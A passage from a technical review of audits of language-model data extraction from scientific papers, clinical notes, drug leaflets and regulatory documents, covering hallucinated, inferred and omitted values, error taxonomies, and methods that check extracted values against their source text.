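The review article also contained mistakes, so Sundaram and colleagues counted records as correct if the model had extracted them correctly but the review had missed them. The experts in Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues' sensor study similarly changed their reference after accepting some of the model's inferences.

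Compositions were the main source of hallucinations in the tables too, accounting for 28 of 32. Two of the other four were values attached to the wrong experimental conditions, and two were misread units. The models also missed 321 records, about ten times the number of hallucinations, so recall was 0.80, compared with a precision of 0.98. The researchers attribute the omissions partly to unusual names for properties and partly to an instruction to leave out uncertain entries.

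### Audits dominated by omissions

Omissions are also the main error in several audits of medical papers. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini in April 2025 on 58 clinical trials from six published meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones). The basic prompt asked for facts and told the models not to infer or estimate. Across all models and prompts, 87.8% of the errors were missing fields and 10.3% were incorrect values. In the rest, the answer was too vague or had the wrong unit.

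Prompts written for each medical topic raised recall by an average of 14.8% and lowered precision by only 0.8%. The models found more of the information without adding many wrong values. But the reference contained only measurements that the meta-analyses had used, so it probably had few blank fields for the models to fill wrongly.

In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) counted fabrications separately from other errors. In May and June 2024, they used ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to extract data from 36 studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Missing and incorrect data made up 91.4% of the errors. The table shows the percentage of each model's errors that the reviewers classed as fabricated.

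| Model | Background details | Clinical outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.4% | 3.9% |

These averages are imprecise. The 95% interval for Gemini's 14.4% runs from 0 to 38.1%. In the first session, Gemini fabricated 11 background details with the ordinary prompt, but only one when a follow-up prompt asked it to find and fix problems in its answer. Those 11 were 21% of its errors but only about 2% of the 504 background fields. Fabrications can also be a small share of errors and still be numerous if the model makes many errors, as Gemini did on the outcome fields, where it got only 27.8% right with the ordinary prompt.

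More recent models don't show a consistent pattern. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, wrong values made up 97.3% of the errors for Claude Opus 4.5, 90.6% for GPT-5.2 and 89.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude wrongly answered "not reported" for only 26 of 2,002 items. But if those 26 were the other 2.7% of its errors, it made about 960 errors and got nearly half of the items wrong.

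Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on orthopaedic papers and found the opposite balance of errors, with most being omissions of minor details, for example about the surgery. The type of field may explain the difference better than the age of the model, because a description of an operation can be incomplete, while a choice from a fixed set of labels is either right or wrong.

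Stronger models also added little unsupported material in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, which covers papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 gave 62 pieces of information that the experts' answers lacked and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 51, all supported by the papers. The smaller GPT-5 Nano gave 69, of which seven were invented or distorted. These results may not apply to short fields, because the models wrote long answers, in which they can explain or qualify a number.

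### Implied numbers and derived statistics

Leaving a number out can be reasonable when a paper only implies it. Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, reviewed 117 publications on extraction from clinical studies, 17 of which used large language models. They describe trials that give the number of participants in each group but not the total, so someone has to add the groups. Dropouts complicate the sum and can make the extracted count too high. Even a dose of "10 or 20 mg" requires the reader to infer that the 10 is in milligrams.

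Several publications in the review link missing, implied and numerical information to hallucinations. In one, models invented participant numbers and guessed other details of trials. The review can't provide an overall rate because it combines studies with different methods. It also describes human annotators who filled gaps with implied information and became less consistent with one another. That inconsistency would affect any model trained or tested on their answers.

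Tan and D'Souza, in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, compared how well models extract values directly with how well they derive statistics. They gave GPT-5.2 and the open-weight model Qwen3-VL 52 papers from five fields, ranging from civil engineering to social science. The models had no calculator and couldn't run code. Some questions asked for one property of a study, such as its country or sample size, and some for several properties correctly linked. Others asked for the mean or median sample size across a field's papers, or the number of papers with a sample above 100. The table gives the average F1 scores.

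| Task and input | Qwen3-VL | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One property, papers read separately | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Linked properties, papers read separately | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Derived statistics, papers read separately | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| One property, all papers together | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Linked properties, all papers together | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Derived statistics, all papers together | 0.20 | 0.07 |

There were only three statistics for each of the five fields, so a score of 0.07 means GPT-5.2 got one out of 15 right. A derived statistic had to match the reference exactly, which usually requires the right number from every paper, so the low scores don't show that the models were bad at arithmetic. A model that read each sample size correctly 90% of the time would get all the numbers from 11 papers right only 31% of the time ($0.9^{11} \approx 0.31$). The other 69% of the time, it would have at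 least one wrong number, which correct arithmetic wouldn't fix.

Subtracting 118 from 240 to get the size of the placebo group is much easier, because both numbers are in the same sentence. For statistics that depend on many papers, it makes more sense to have the model extract the inputs and let ordinary software do the calculation. People can then check each input and notice a missing one before it changes the mean.

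### True values from outside the paper

An auditor who checks only for accuracy will accept a true value that the model learned in training, even though the paper doesn't contain it.

For *Ghost Entities*, the company Scidonia had three models extract names, events and relationships from eight documents and cite a phrase in support of each item. Scidonia claims that the cited phrase gave no support for 11.5% of the relationships extracted by GPT-5.4, compared with 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. It says most of the unsupported items it looked up were true.

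Most of GPT-5.4's cases must have come from one document, Wikipedia's article on large language models, where 169 of its 231 relationships lacked support. Many of them linked a research paper to its author. For example, GPT-5.4 correctly linked the GPT-3 paper to Tom B. Brown, one of its authors, but the phrase it cited contained only the paper's title. Scidonia concludes that the model supplied the name from memory.

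The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because Scidonia compared each item only with the cited phrase, not the whole document. Wikipedia's references normally list a paper's authors next to its title, so GPT-5.4 may have read the name and cited too little text. Scidonia notes that some of Claude's flagged items, including the television series *South Park*, do appear in the article. These are citation errors, which matter to anyone tracing a fact to its source, but they aren't evidence that the model used background knowledge.

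Academic evidence is thinner than Scidonia's numbers suggest:

- *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) audits a small model on papers about computer simulations of materials. When the schema forced the model to give a value, it sometimes inserted a canonical one. In 30 other cases, it marked a value as reported while quoting a passage that said the opposite.
- *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) has a separate error type for external context and world knowledge. The researchers added it only after a second round of testing with experts. The models were answering questions about papers, not filling in fields.
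- In *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software*, researchers asked free versions of four chatbots which software five articles had used. For a narrative review that used none, all four named SPSS, R or SAS, which are common in medical research. But the researchers supplied only the articles' identification numbers, so the chatbots may never have read the text.

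Schmidt and colleagues also mention models with extra training on randomized trials. When given other kinds of study, these models filled in details one would expect only in a randomized trial. This error is the closest parallel to the mean age of 54 in the diabetes record.

A model might also reproduce values from a paper in its training data. Oami and colleagues checked for this by comparing open-access papers, which are more likely to be in the training data, with paywalled ones. ChatGPT-4o and Claude extracted outcomes slightly more accurately from the paywalled papers, while Gemini did better on the open-access ones. Prior exposure to the papers therefore doesn't seem to explain the models' accuracy, but the comparison can't rule out guesses based on what is typical.

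Researchers could test this more directly by deleting a paper's mean age of 54, or changing it to 61, and running the extraction again. If the model still returned 54, the number couldn't have come from the edited paper.

### How error categories hide derived values

Even a careful audit may not reveal how many values a model derived, because most error categories describe whether a value is wrong, not whether the paper states it. Oami and colleagues define fabricated data as "false data considered to be hallucinations", so a correct guess doesn't count. Their "incorrect" category covers data from the wrong patient group or time point, and an auditor could easily put a faulty calculation there too.

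The UK Health Security Agency came closer to separating these cases. Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, checked 173 fields that Meta's Llama 3 70B had filled from 24 public health studies. In one of their categories, "not stated in article", an answer is acceptable if the model inferred the right value or correctly said that the information was missing. For example, a model may recognize an ecological study (one that compares whole populations) when the paper never uses the term.

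This is a sensible rule for reviewers who want usable data, but it puts correct inferences and correct nulls in the same category, so we can't tell from the six fields in that category how often the model inferred something. According to the reviewers' comments, when the prompt asked for any relevant subgroups of participants, the model sometimes inferred subgroups that the paper didn't describe. For the study period, it sometimes gave the dates when the journal received or accepted the manuscript.

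Li and colleagues used Gemini to classify the errors and showed it only the extracted value and the reference answer. They define a hallucination as a value that is not "present or justifiable in the original text", but Gemini couldn't check the text. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample of 900 fields, but they too compared the values with the reference.

The table applies the three sets of definitions to values from the diabetes trial. It assumes that the reference is blank for all three fields, and that 12 weeks and 54 happen to be true.

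| Value | Li and colleagues | Oami and colleagues | Simmons and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo group of 122 (calculated) | Hallucinated | No error, or "other" | Not stated, acceptable |
| Trial length of 12 weeks (inferred) | Hallucinated | No error, or "other" | Not stated, acceptable |
| Mean age of 54 (guess) | Hallucinated | No error, or "other" | Hallucination, unacceptable |

Only Simmons and colleagues' definitions separate the guess from the other two values. An auditor who knew that 54 was the true value might still be tempted to accept it as a correct inference.

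The error categories in other audits make the distinction even harder to draw. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* lists "unsupported or invented content" as one type of error and the inclusion of unsupported or irrelevant information as another, so an unsupported value could go into either. The neuroimaging audit classified every error as a wrong value or an omission, so if a model entered a number that the paper didn't report, the audit must have counted it as a wrong value or not counted it at all.

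An audit can also penalize a model for not deriving a value. In one case counted as incorrect in Li and colleagues' benchmark, the model listed separate measurements of bone density, while the reference gave their combined mean. If the paper reported only the separate measurements, then the annotator calculated the mean, and the model was marked wrong for following the instruction not to infer or estimate.

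Auditors could avoid much of this confusion by giving each value two labels, one for whether it is correct and one for whether the paper states it, implies it or doesn't contain it. They would need to label correct values as well as errors. Some extraction systems, such as the materials workflow that logs each value's origin, already record part of this information. With both labels, Sundaram and colleagues could have reported how many compositions their models calculated correctly, as well as the ones they got wrong.

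## Error audits of data extracted from medical records and regulatory documents

Doctors and nurses write notes for colleagues who can fill in the rest, whereas researchers write papers for strangers and so usually try to state whatever a reader needs. A nurse who records that she elevated a patient's leg and changed the dressing may see no reason to add whether the patient can walk. If a model later has to fill in a field for mobility, its only evidence is the elevated leg and the changed dressing.

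When a medical record doesn't mention a problem, the problem may have been absent, a test may have been normal, or nobody may have checked. Williams (2021), in *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data*, notes that coded records rarely document that a doctor looked for a disease and didn't find it. Researchers therefore treat a missing code as "no disease", which he divides into a "strong no" and a "weak no" depending on how much information supports it. The assumption can be dangerous. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) reports that treating undocumented findings as normal made about one patient in twelve look less urgent than they were.

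An omission is good evidence of absence only if the document is presented as complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) illustrates this with the drug label for atropine. If a reader searches the full warnings section and doesn't find the phrase "Impaired Renal Function", they can safely say that the section doesn't include it. The label's Highlights carry a notice that they leave information out, so a reader who has only the Highlights should answer "unknown". Most medical notes don't indicate whether they are complete.

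Models are also inconsistent in how they record findings that a document doesn't mention. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* tested two GPT-5.4 models with three differently worded prompts on 17 fields, each to be filled with "yes", "no" or "not documented". Much of the disagreement between prompts disappeared when "no" and "not documented" were counted as the same answer. The answers mostly agreed across prompts on which findings were present, but differed on whether to record an unmentioned finding as "no".

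### From an elevated leg to a risk score

Hospital patients who spend a long time in bed can develop blood clots in their veins. Doctors estimate the risk with checklists such as the Padua score, which has 11 items, and the Caprini score, which has nearly 40. In *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models fill in both checklists from Chinese hospital records. They developed their prompts on 50 cases from 10 hospitals and tested them on 200 cases from 20 others. Two doctors annotated each record from the same text the models received, without seeing the models' answers, and a third settled disagreements.

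The basic prompt gave only the task and the output format, and the complex prompt added medical definitions and worked examples. For the expert prompt, 19 senior clinicians reviewed the rules for each item and the phrases that usually signal it in Chinese records. The researchers compared six open-weight models during development and chose Qwen3-Next for the test. The table shows Qwen3-Next's average F1 per item.

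| Prompt | Padua | Caprini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Complex | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Expert | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The list of phrases probably helped because it defined in advance which cues count as evidence. But no list can cover everything that doctors and nurses write, and the remaining errors were concentrated in a few items. For "confined to bed (>72 h)", the model missed only three patients to whom the item applied, but 20 of its 105 "yes" answers were incorrect, or nearly one in five.

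Unlike most auditors, Ma and colleagues could look for the cause of an error, because they had saved the model's written reasoning. In one case, the record didn't describe the patient's activity, and the error developed in these steps:

1. The record mentions "elevation of the affected limb" and "limb dressing" after an operation.
2. The model concludes that the patient has been in bed for more than 72 hours and answers "yes".
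3. Ordinary software adds the points for that item, which is 2 in MSD Manuals' *Risk Assessment for Thrombosis*.
4. The software assigns a risk group from the total: low for 0–1 points, moderate for 2, high for 3–4 and highest for 5 or more.

Suppose the patient is 35 and has no risk factor except minor surgery, which is worth 1 point. The inferred bed rest raises the total from 1 to 3 and moves the patient from low to high risk, skipping the moderate group. A doctor who sees only the score can't tell that the model inferred bed rest from a dressing.

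The model also inferred cancer, worth another 2 points, from orders for tumour-related tests and other suggestive details. Doctors order such tests to find out whether a patient has cancer, so an order is weak evidence of cancer. The cancer item had seven false positives and no false negatives. Ma and colleagues reviewed only some of the errors, so it is unknown how many came from inferences like these.

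They think such inferences contributed to the model's tendency to overestimate Caprini risk. The model identified 96% of the highest-risk patients but only 22% of the low-risk ones. The 22% figure is imprecise because the published rates imply that there were only nine low-risk patients, two of whom the model identified.

Some of the errors may be less serious than they look. The Caprini score has a separate 1-point item for medical patients currently on bed rest, and the model missed 20 of the 36 patients who qualified. It also wrongly marked 20 patients as confined to bed for over 72 hours. If these were largely the same patients, the model overestimated how long they had been in bed but didn't make up the bed rest. The study doesn't report the overlap.

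The model does not always lean towards "yes". On Padua's item for reduced mobility, it missed 13 patients and wrongly flagged three. *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms* (Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model leaned towards "unknown" on notes from an Italian emergency department.

Ma and colleagues scored every item as present or absent. If nobody recorded whether a patient was in bed, the experts' "no" was also an inference from a missing entry, and a weak no in Williams's terms. The model's "yes" was unjustified, but the record can't show that it was false.

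### Vague reports and valid formats

Vague wording can cause similar errors, although the clearest example comes from a study with inconsistent numbers. *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data* (Hart and Bergamaschi, 2026) tested seven models on 864 artificial excerpts from breast-cancer reports, 419 of which had no correct value for the field. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced 21 false positives, typically when the text was too vague to specify a value.

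Twenty-one false positives in 419 cases would be an error rate of 5%. But the study's results table gives Gemini a specificity of 99.5%, which implies only about two false positives. The study doesn't explain the difference, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%.

In the one false positive that the study prints, the field is a score for glandular differentiation (how far the tumour still forms gland-like structures). Gemini answered "Cannot be determined", while the reference answer was "Score 3". The only information in the text is that the tumour is malignant, so Gemini was right and the reference value is unsupported. The software that generated the excerpt may have started with a score of 3 and failed to include it in the text.

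Hart and Bergamaschi also used 90 real reports, from which Gemini correctly extracted 87.7% of 6,651 values. Experts had annotated only the values that were present, so this test couldn't detect when Gemini entered a value in a field that should have been blank.

Kirchsteiger, Heiler and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline*, used GPT-4o to extract 36 fields from each of ten Austrian medication leaflets for a mobile app. The output followed the prescribed format in every field that had one, and every leaflet's data passed validation against FHIR, a standard for exchanging health information. But the precautions field was fully correct for only two leaflets, and the drug interactions field was fully correct for three.

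Most of those errors involved missing or badly grouped information. But in early testing, GPT-4o had also written dosage instructions for age groups the leaflet didn't mention. A leaflet may leave out children because the drug is unsuitable for them or because nobody has tested it on them, and a plausible dose would hide both possibilities. Kirchsteiger and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the model to return "None" when the leaflet lacked the information.

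Their software then added a smaller inference. It omitted optional fields with no value but changed the remaining nulls to "not applicable". To a patient, that label means the question doesn't apply, but a null shows only that the model found no answer.

### Near-perfect recall in hydropower licences

Splitting a long document into pieces makes missing values more common, because each piece lacks most of the information. In *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction*, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory split eight US hydropower licences into 209 overlapping pieces of about 1,000 words. From each piece, seven open-weight models had to extract 17 fields, such as the dam's name, minimum water flow and generating capacity, and return null for anything missing.

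The researchers tried two kinds of reasoning. In the first, a chain-of-thought prompt led the model through six steps, such as identifying the document and searching for details of water flow, before it filled in the fields. In the second, which they call reflective reasoning, the model extracted values with an ordinary prompt and then checked them against the text. The strictest check was supposed to reject any value not in the text word for word.

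| Model | Precision, ordinary prompt | Recall, ordinary prompt | F1, ordinary prompt | F1, chain of thought | F1, strict check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Llama 1B | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3B | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
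| Llama 70B | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

With the ordinary prompt, the three smallest models had the highest recall and by far the lowest precision. About four in five of the values they entered were wrong. An older system built on hand-written rules reached an F1 of 0.55, higher than any of the three models reached with any prompt.

High recall and low precision go together when a model almost never returns null. Suppose a piece of a licence states four of the 17 values, and a model fills in all 17 fields and gets three right. If the scorer counts the other 14 entries as false positives and only blanks as false negatives, precision is 3/17, or 18%, and recall is 3/3, or 100%, even though the model got one of the four stated values wrong. The study's scorer probably worked similarly, since a model with 0.6 billion parameters is unlikely to have extracted 98% of the values correctly.

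The researchers conclude that near-perfect recall can be a sign of failure. This is true when precision is low, which is easy to check by counting the fields the model left null. They explain the pattern with signal detection theory. A stated value gives the model something to detect, such as a number next to a unit, but nothing in the text marks a value as missing, so the model has no signal to leave the field null.

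This account is plausible, but one of the findings the paper cites for it is weak evidence. Every model had an F1 of 0 on annual mean flow and annual peak flow, which the paper attributes to models filling in values that the licences never give. If the licences never give these values, however, no model could score above 0, whether it filled in the field once or 200 times.

#### The proposed 14-billion-parameter threshold

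The study's main practical claim is that models start to benefit from checking their own output at about 14 billion parameters. In smaller models, the check lowered F1 to 0.13 or less, but it raised Qwen 14B's F1 from 0.55 to 0.64.

The recall figures behind this claim can't be right as they stand. Qwen 14B's recall rises from 0.49 to 1.00 after the check, but a check that only removes values can't add ones the model missed. If recall had stayed at 0.49, the reported precision of 0.47 would give an F1 of 0.48, which is lower than without the check.

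Llama 3B's results have the same problem. About 21 of every 100 values it entered were correct, and the strict check rejected 89 of every 100. At most 11 of those 21 correct values could remain, so recall should have fallen by nearly half or more, but the study reports that it rose to 1.00. The calculation may have dropped rejected and blank values instead of counting them as misses. The rejection rate also contradicts the claim that small models rarely reject a value, though they may have rejected the wrong ones.

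Even if the figures were right, they wouldn't establish a threshold at 14 billion parameters. The researchers tested nothing between 3 and 14 billion, so any change could have happened anywhere in that range. Above 14 billion, the strict check improved Llama 70B but lowered the F1 of GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 32B. The models also come from different families, and the researchers ran each setup only once.

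With the ordinary prompt, the four larger models extracted data much better than the three smaller ones. The results only partly support the researchers' suggestion that chain-of-thought prompts encourage models to invent values. Precision fell in all four larger models with these prompts, but in Qwen 32B recall fell more, from 0.86 to 0.27, so its main new error was omitting values that the licence contained.

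All these scores depend on reference answers written by another language model, GPT-4o mini. Its first set of answers left so many fields null that the researchers thought they couldn't compare the models, so they adjusted the instructions until it accepted more values. Some values counted as correct might have been false positives under the first set.

### When an expert would make the same inference

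An expert who reads about an elevated leg also makes inferences. She might conclude that the patient had an operation and spent some time in bed. But the field is for bed rest of more than 72 hours, and a patient can go home on crutches the day after an operation. Whether an inference is reasonable depends on both the cue and how precise a claim the field requires.

Researchers can find out which inferences experts share by asking them separately what is written in a text and what they conclude from it. i2b2, a US research programme, did this for a 2008 competition on hospital records. Two obesity specialists judged whether each patient had any of 16 conditions, first using only explicit statements in the text and then using what it implied. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was lower in the second set of judgments for 13 of the 16 conditions.

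| Condition | Kappa, text only | Kappa, implied |
|---|---|---|
| Venous insufficiency | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Acid reflux | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Asthma | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Sleep apnoea | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Coronary disease | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The comparison isn't exact, because the specialists could answer "unmentioned" only when judging the text. Still, it suggests that a schema designer could reasonably accept inferred values for sleep apnoea but should be wary of them for venous insufficiency. i2b2 released implied judgments only where the two specialists agreed, so scores on them don't measure how well a system handles inferences that experts dispute.

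When the reference answers include experts' inferences, a model that keeps to the text is marked wrong. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* counted it as a miss when a model failed to record diabetes, as sometimes happened, from a note that mentioned only "regular metformin use". Metformin is mainly a diabetes drug, but doctors also prescribe it for other conditions, such as polycystic ovary syndrome. In *Multicriteria Optimization of Language Models for Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction*, an annotator used clinical reasoning that went beyond the written guidelines to mark a symptom as present. All the models followed the guidelines, so their answers were scored as wrong.

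Another audit counted inferences from medication as errors. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, asked GPT-5.2 which of 17 kinds of symptom appeared in each of 100 notes. On average, the model found 92% of the symptoms that annotators had marked, with a precision of 73%. The researchers then reread its apparent false positives and found none that was clearly a hallucination. Some were inferences from a prescribed drug or from weak indirect evidence, some confused past symptoms with current ones, and some were real symptoms that the annotators had overlooked.

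Hier and colleagues kept their reference labels unchanged after seeing the model's output, unlike the experts in the sensor study, but the labels were already uncertain. The two annotators, a neurologist and a pre-medical student, had disagreed on 9.7% of them. The neurologist settled these 165 disagreements and sided with the student in 72.

### When the reference is blank by mistake

A value can also count as a false positive because the person who filled in the reference missed it. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to extract 61 details per patient from German notes on prostate-cancer radiotherapy. They compared its answers with a research database that nurses and doctors had filled in during routine work, as reported in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*. The researchers checked the database entries for ten test patients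 and found that about 7.5% needed correction.

One check concerned the date of each patient's first ECOG score, a rating of how well someone copes with daily activities. In the 90 development cases, the model gave a date for 24 patients who had none in the database. Strict scoring against the database would have counted all 24 as false positives, but the researchers reread the notes and found dates for 23 of those patients.

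The study describes the model as having found these 23 dates, but its detailed table shows that only 14 of the model's dates were correct. Eight were wrong, and one was 1 January 1901, which appears to be the placeholder that the prompt prescribed for missing information. In the remaining one of the 24 apparent false positives, the model gave an unsupported date, 9 March 2022, for the patient without a date in the notes.

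Nachbar and colleagues' scoring scheme makes such cases easier to find. It separately counts values that contradict the reference, values added where the reference says "Unknown", and values added where the reference is blank. In the test set, where they had verified the reference, the last two categories made up 5.5% of the results. The researchers call these hallucinations and attribute most of them to confusion between tumour stages based on examination and those based on tissue removed in surgery. If a note gives only one of these stages, a model could easily fill in the field for the other.

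With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the overall match rate on the test set fell from 83.8% to 80% because the model filled in more of the fields that were blank in the reference. It matched about as many of the specific values.

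## Tests of methods that check values against the source

People who run extraction on thousands of new documents usually have no reference answers, which take expert time to produce and can contain mistakes. They have to check each value against its own document. Software can search the text for the value or for the model's evidence quote, judge whether the quote supports the value, or recompute the value from quoted numbers.

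The table shows how these checks apply to the diabetes trial record, assuming that the model attached a real sentence from the passage to every value and that the support check is strict.

| Value | Value in text? | Quote in text? | Quote supports value? | Recomputed from quoted numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 enrolled | yes | yes | yes | not needed |
| 118 in drug group | yes | yes | yes | not needed |
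| 122 in placebo group | no | yes | yes | yes, 240 − 118 |
| HbA1c change of −0.8 | no | yes | yes | yes, 7.6 − 8.4 |
| 39 dropouts | no | yes | no | no, "about a third" isn't exact |
| 79 completers | no | yes | no | no, 39 isn't in the passage |
| 12 weeks | yes, as "12" | yes | no | nothing to compute |
| Mean age of 54 | no | yes | no | no inputs |

Searching the passage for each value nearly enforces strict grounding. Its only mistake under that rule is to accept 12 weeks because the passage contains "12". The search rejects both 39 and 122 because neither number appears in the passage. To keep 122 and reject 39, software has to judge support or redo the arithmetic. The quote check accepts all eight values.

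### Searching for the value

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which describes a system for business documents, calls a value's absence from the source the strongest possible sign of hallucination. The system tries an exact match, then an approximate one. It also looks for the value near an expected label such as "Total:", because a matching number may have a different role in the document, as the "12" does in the trial passage. This works well on invoices but is less useful for running prose, where numbers rarely have labels.

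Absence from the source text is a much weaker sign of unsupported inference when the model rewords what it reads. In *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn Volvo's 2024 annual report into facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "EBIT margin, has value, 3.4%". They then used pattern matching to search for the exact wording of each subject and object in the five sentences the model had read. They found no match for 65.2% of the subjects and 22.5% of the objects.

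A second language model checked whether each missing item was present in some other form, and the failure rates fell to 1.6% and 0.24%. If its judgments were right, pattern matching alone would have deleted nearly two thirds of the facts, even though almost all of those facts were sound.

The researchers checked only ten of the judge's decisions. All ten were correct, but a sample this small is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 72%. If the judge was wrong about only 5% of the subjects it cleared, the real rate of unsupported subjects would be about 4.8%, three times the reported figure.

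The judge may also have applied a looser standard than the paper's own definition. By that definition, "The Group" is a hallucinated subject if the text says only "Net cash was SEK 27.1 (27.5) bn", even though it is safe to infer that the figure in a company's annual report refers to that company. But Wesslund and colleagues explain many of the subjects the judge cleared as cases in which the model correctly named a subject that the text left implicit.

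Neither step checks whether the parts of a fact belong together. The bracketed 27.5 is presumably the previous year's figure. A record giving it as the current net cash would pass, because "Net cash" and "27.5" both appear in the text.

### Searching for the quote

Quote checks often fail because the software searches the wrong text. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a large database of plant and animal traits in which 536,231 quotes failed an exact-match check. A single field, which records a species' status under CITES, the treaty on wildlife trade, accounted for 37.1% of the failures. The model had read the status from a separate data field, as intended, but the software searched only the descriptive text, so these failures are not evidence that the model invented anything.

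Tables and figures cause similar problems. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) compared each quote with text parsed from the PDF and counted poor matches as hallucinations. The table shows how the rate depended on the required similarity.

| Required similarity | All quotes | Without descriptions of tables and figures |
|---|---|---|
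| 80% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 6.1% | 0.6% |

Leaving out tables and figures lowered the rate far more than loosening the threshold did. The parser may have scrambled the tables, or the model may have described the figures in its own words. Either would make a correct value fail a text match. But a team that leaves tables and figures out of its check also won't catch unsupported values there, and many papers report their main numbers in them.

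A stricter quote check also requires the value to agree with its quote. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) tested this on records of satellite vibration tests. The value's numbers and units had to match the quote, and for some fields the quote also had to contain particular words. The limit at which a test must stop, for example, needed a quote that mentioned aborting. If a value failed, the software set it to null.

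The software emptied 61 fields, of which 53 had been correct and 8 wrong. The correct values failed the check because the models had shortened their quotes or left out part of the evidence. The removals lowered recall to 0.893 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 0.915 for Qwen-plus. The paper defends them by arguing that a later check can detect a missing value but not a plausible wrong one. That is a fair reason to delete values nobody can review, but if a reviewer is available, it makes more sense to send them the 61 fields, since they would confirm the 53 correct values and fix the 8 wrong ones.

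### SafePassage: judging whether the quote supports the value

Barrow and colleagues combine a quote check with a support check. Their system, SafePassage, works in three steps:

1. The model returns each value with a short quote copied from the document.
2. Software finds the stretch of the document that best matches the quote and rejects the value if the match is poor.
3. A scoring model judges whether that stretch supports the value.

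The second step allows for copying errors, which affected 5 to 10% of the best models' quotes and 42% of Llama 4 Scout's. Besides correcting typos, the models dropped or added words and occasionally translated between English and French. SafePassage therefore aligns the quote with the document character by character and computes

$$s=\frac{M}{L}$$

where *L* is the length of the best alignment and *M* is the number of characters that match. It keeps a value if *s* is at least 0.6. In the paper's example, 31 of 35 characters match, so *s* is 0.886.

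This threshold is too loose to catch misquoted numbers. If a model misquoted the trial passage as "We enrolled 340 patients", 23 of the 24 characters would match and *s* would be 0.96. But the scoring model in the third step receives the document's words instead of the misquote, so it would compare the value 340 with "We enrolled 240 patients" and could reject it.

To score a value, SafePassage turns it into a short statement, such as "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17", and checks whether the matched text supports it. The researchers tested several scoring models, including GPT-4.1 and DeBERTaV3, on values that nine language models had extracted from Canadian refugee decisions. DeBERTaV3 is a small model that, like BERT, processes text but doesn't generate it. They tested it untuned, tuned on 500 human judgments, and tuned first on about 40,000 judgments by GPT-4.1 and then on the human ones.

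The last two columns below convert the published precision and recall into counts for every 100 unsupported values.

| Scorer | F1 | Unsupported values caught | Supported values wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, untuned | 0.253 | 21 | 45 |
| HHEM 2.1, an off-the-shelf hallucination detector | 0.364 | 24 | 6 |
| DeBERTaV3, human judgments | 0.822 | 72 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.827 | 78 | 11 |
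| DeBERTaV3, GPT-4.1 and human judgments | 0.891 | 86 | 7 |

The best scorer caught more errors than GPT-4.1 and raised fewer false alarms. It costs less than a dollar per million values, compared with about $2,000 for GPT-4.1. The 500 human judgments took two hours. A tuned scorer is therefore practical for a team with one stable schema, though a new schema would probably need new judgments.

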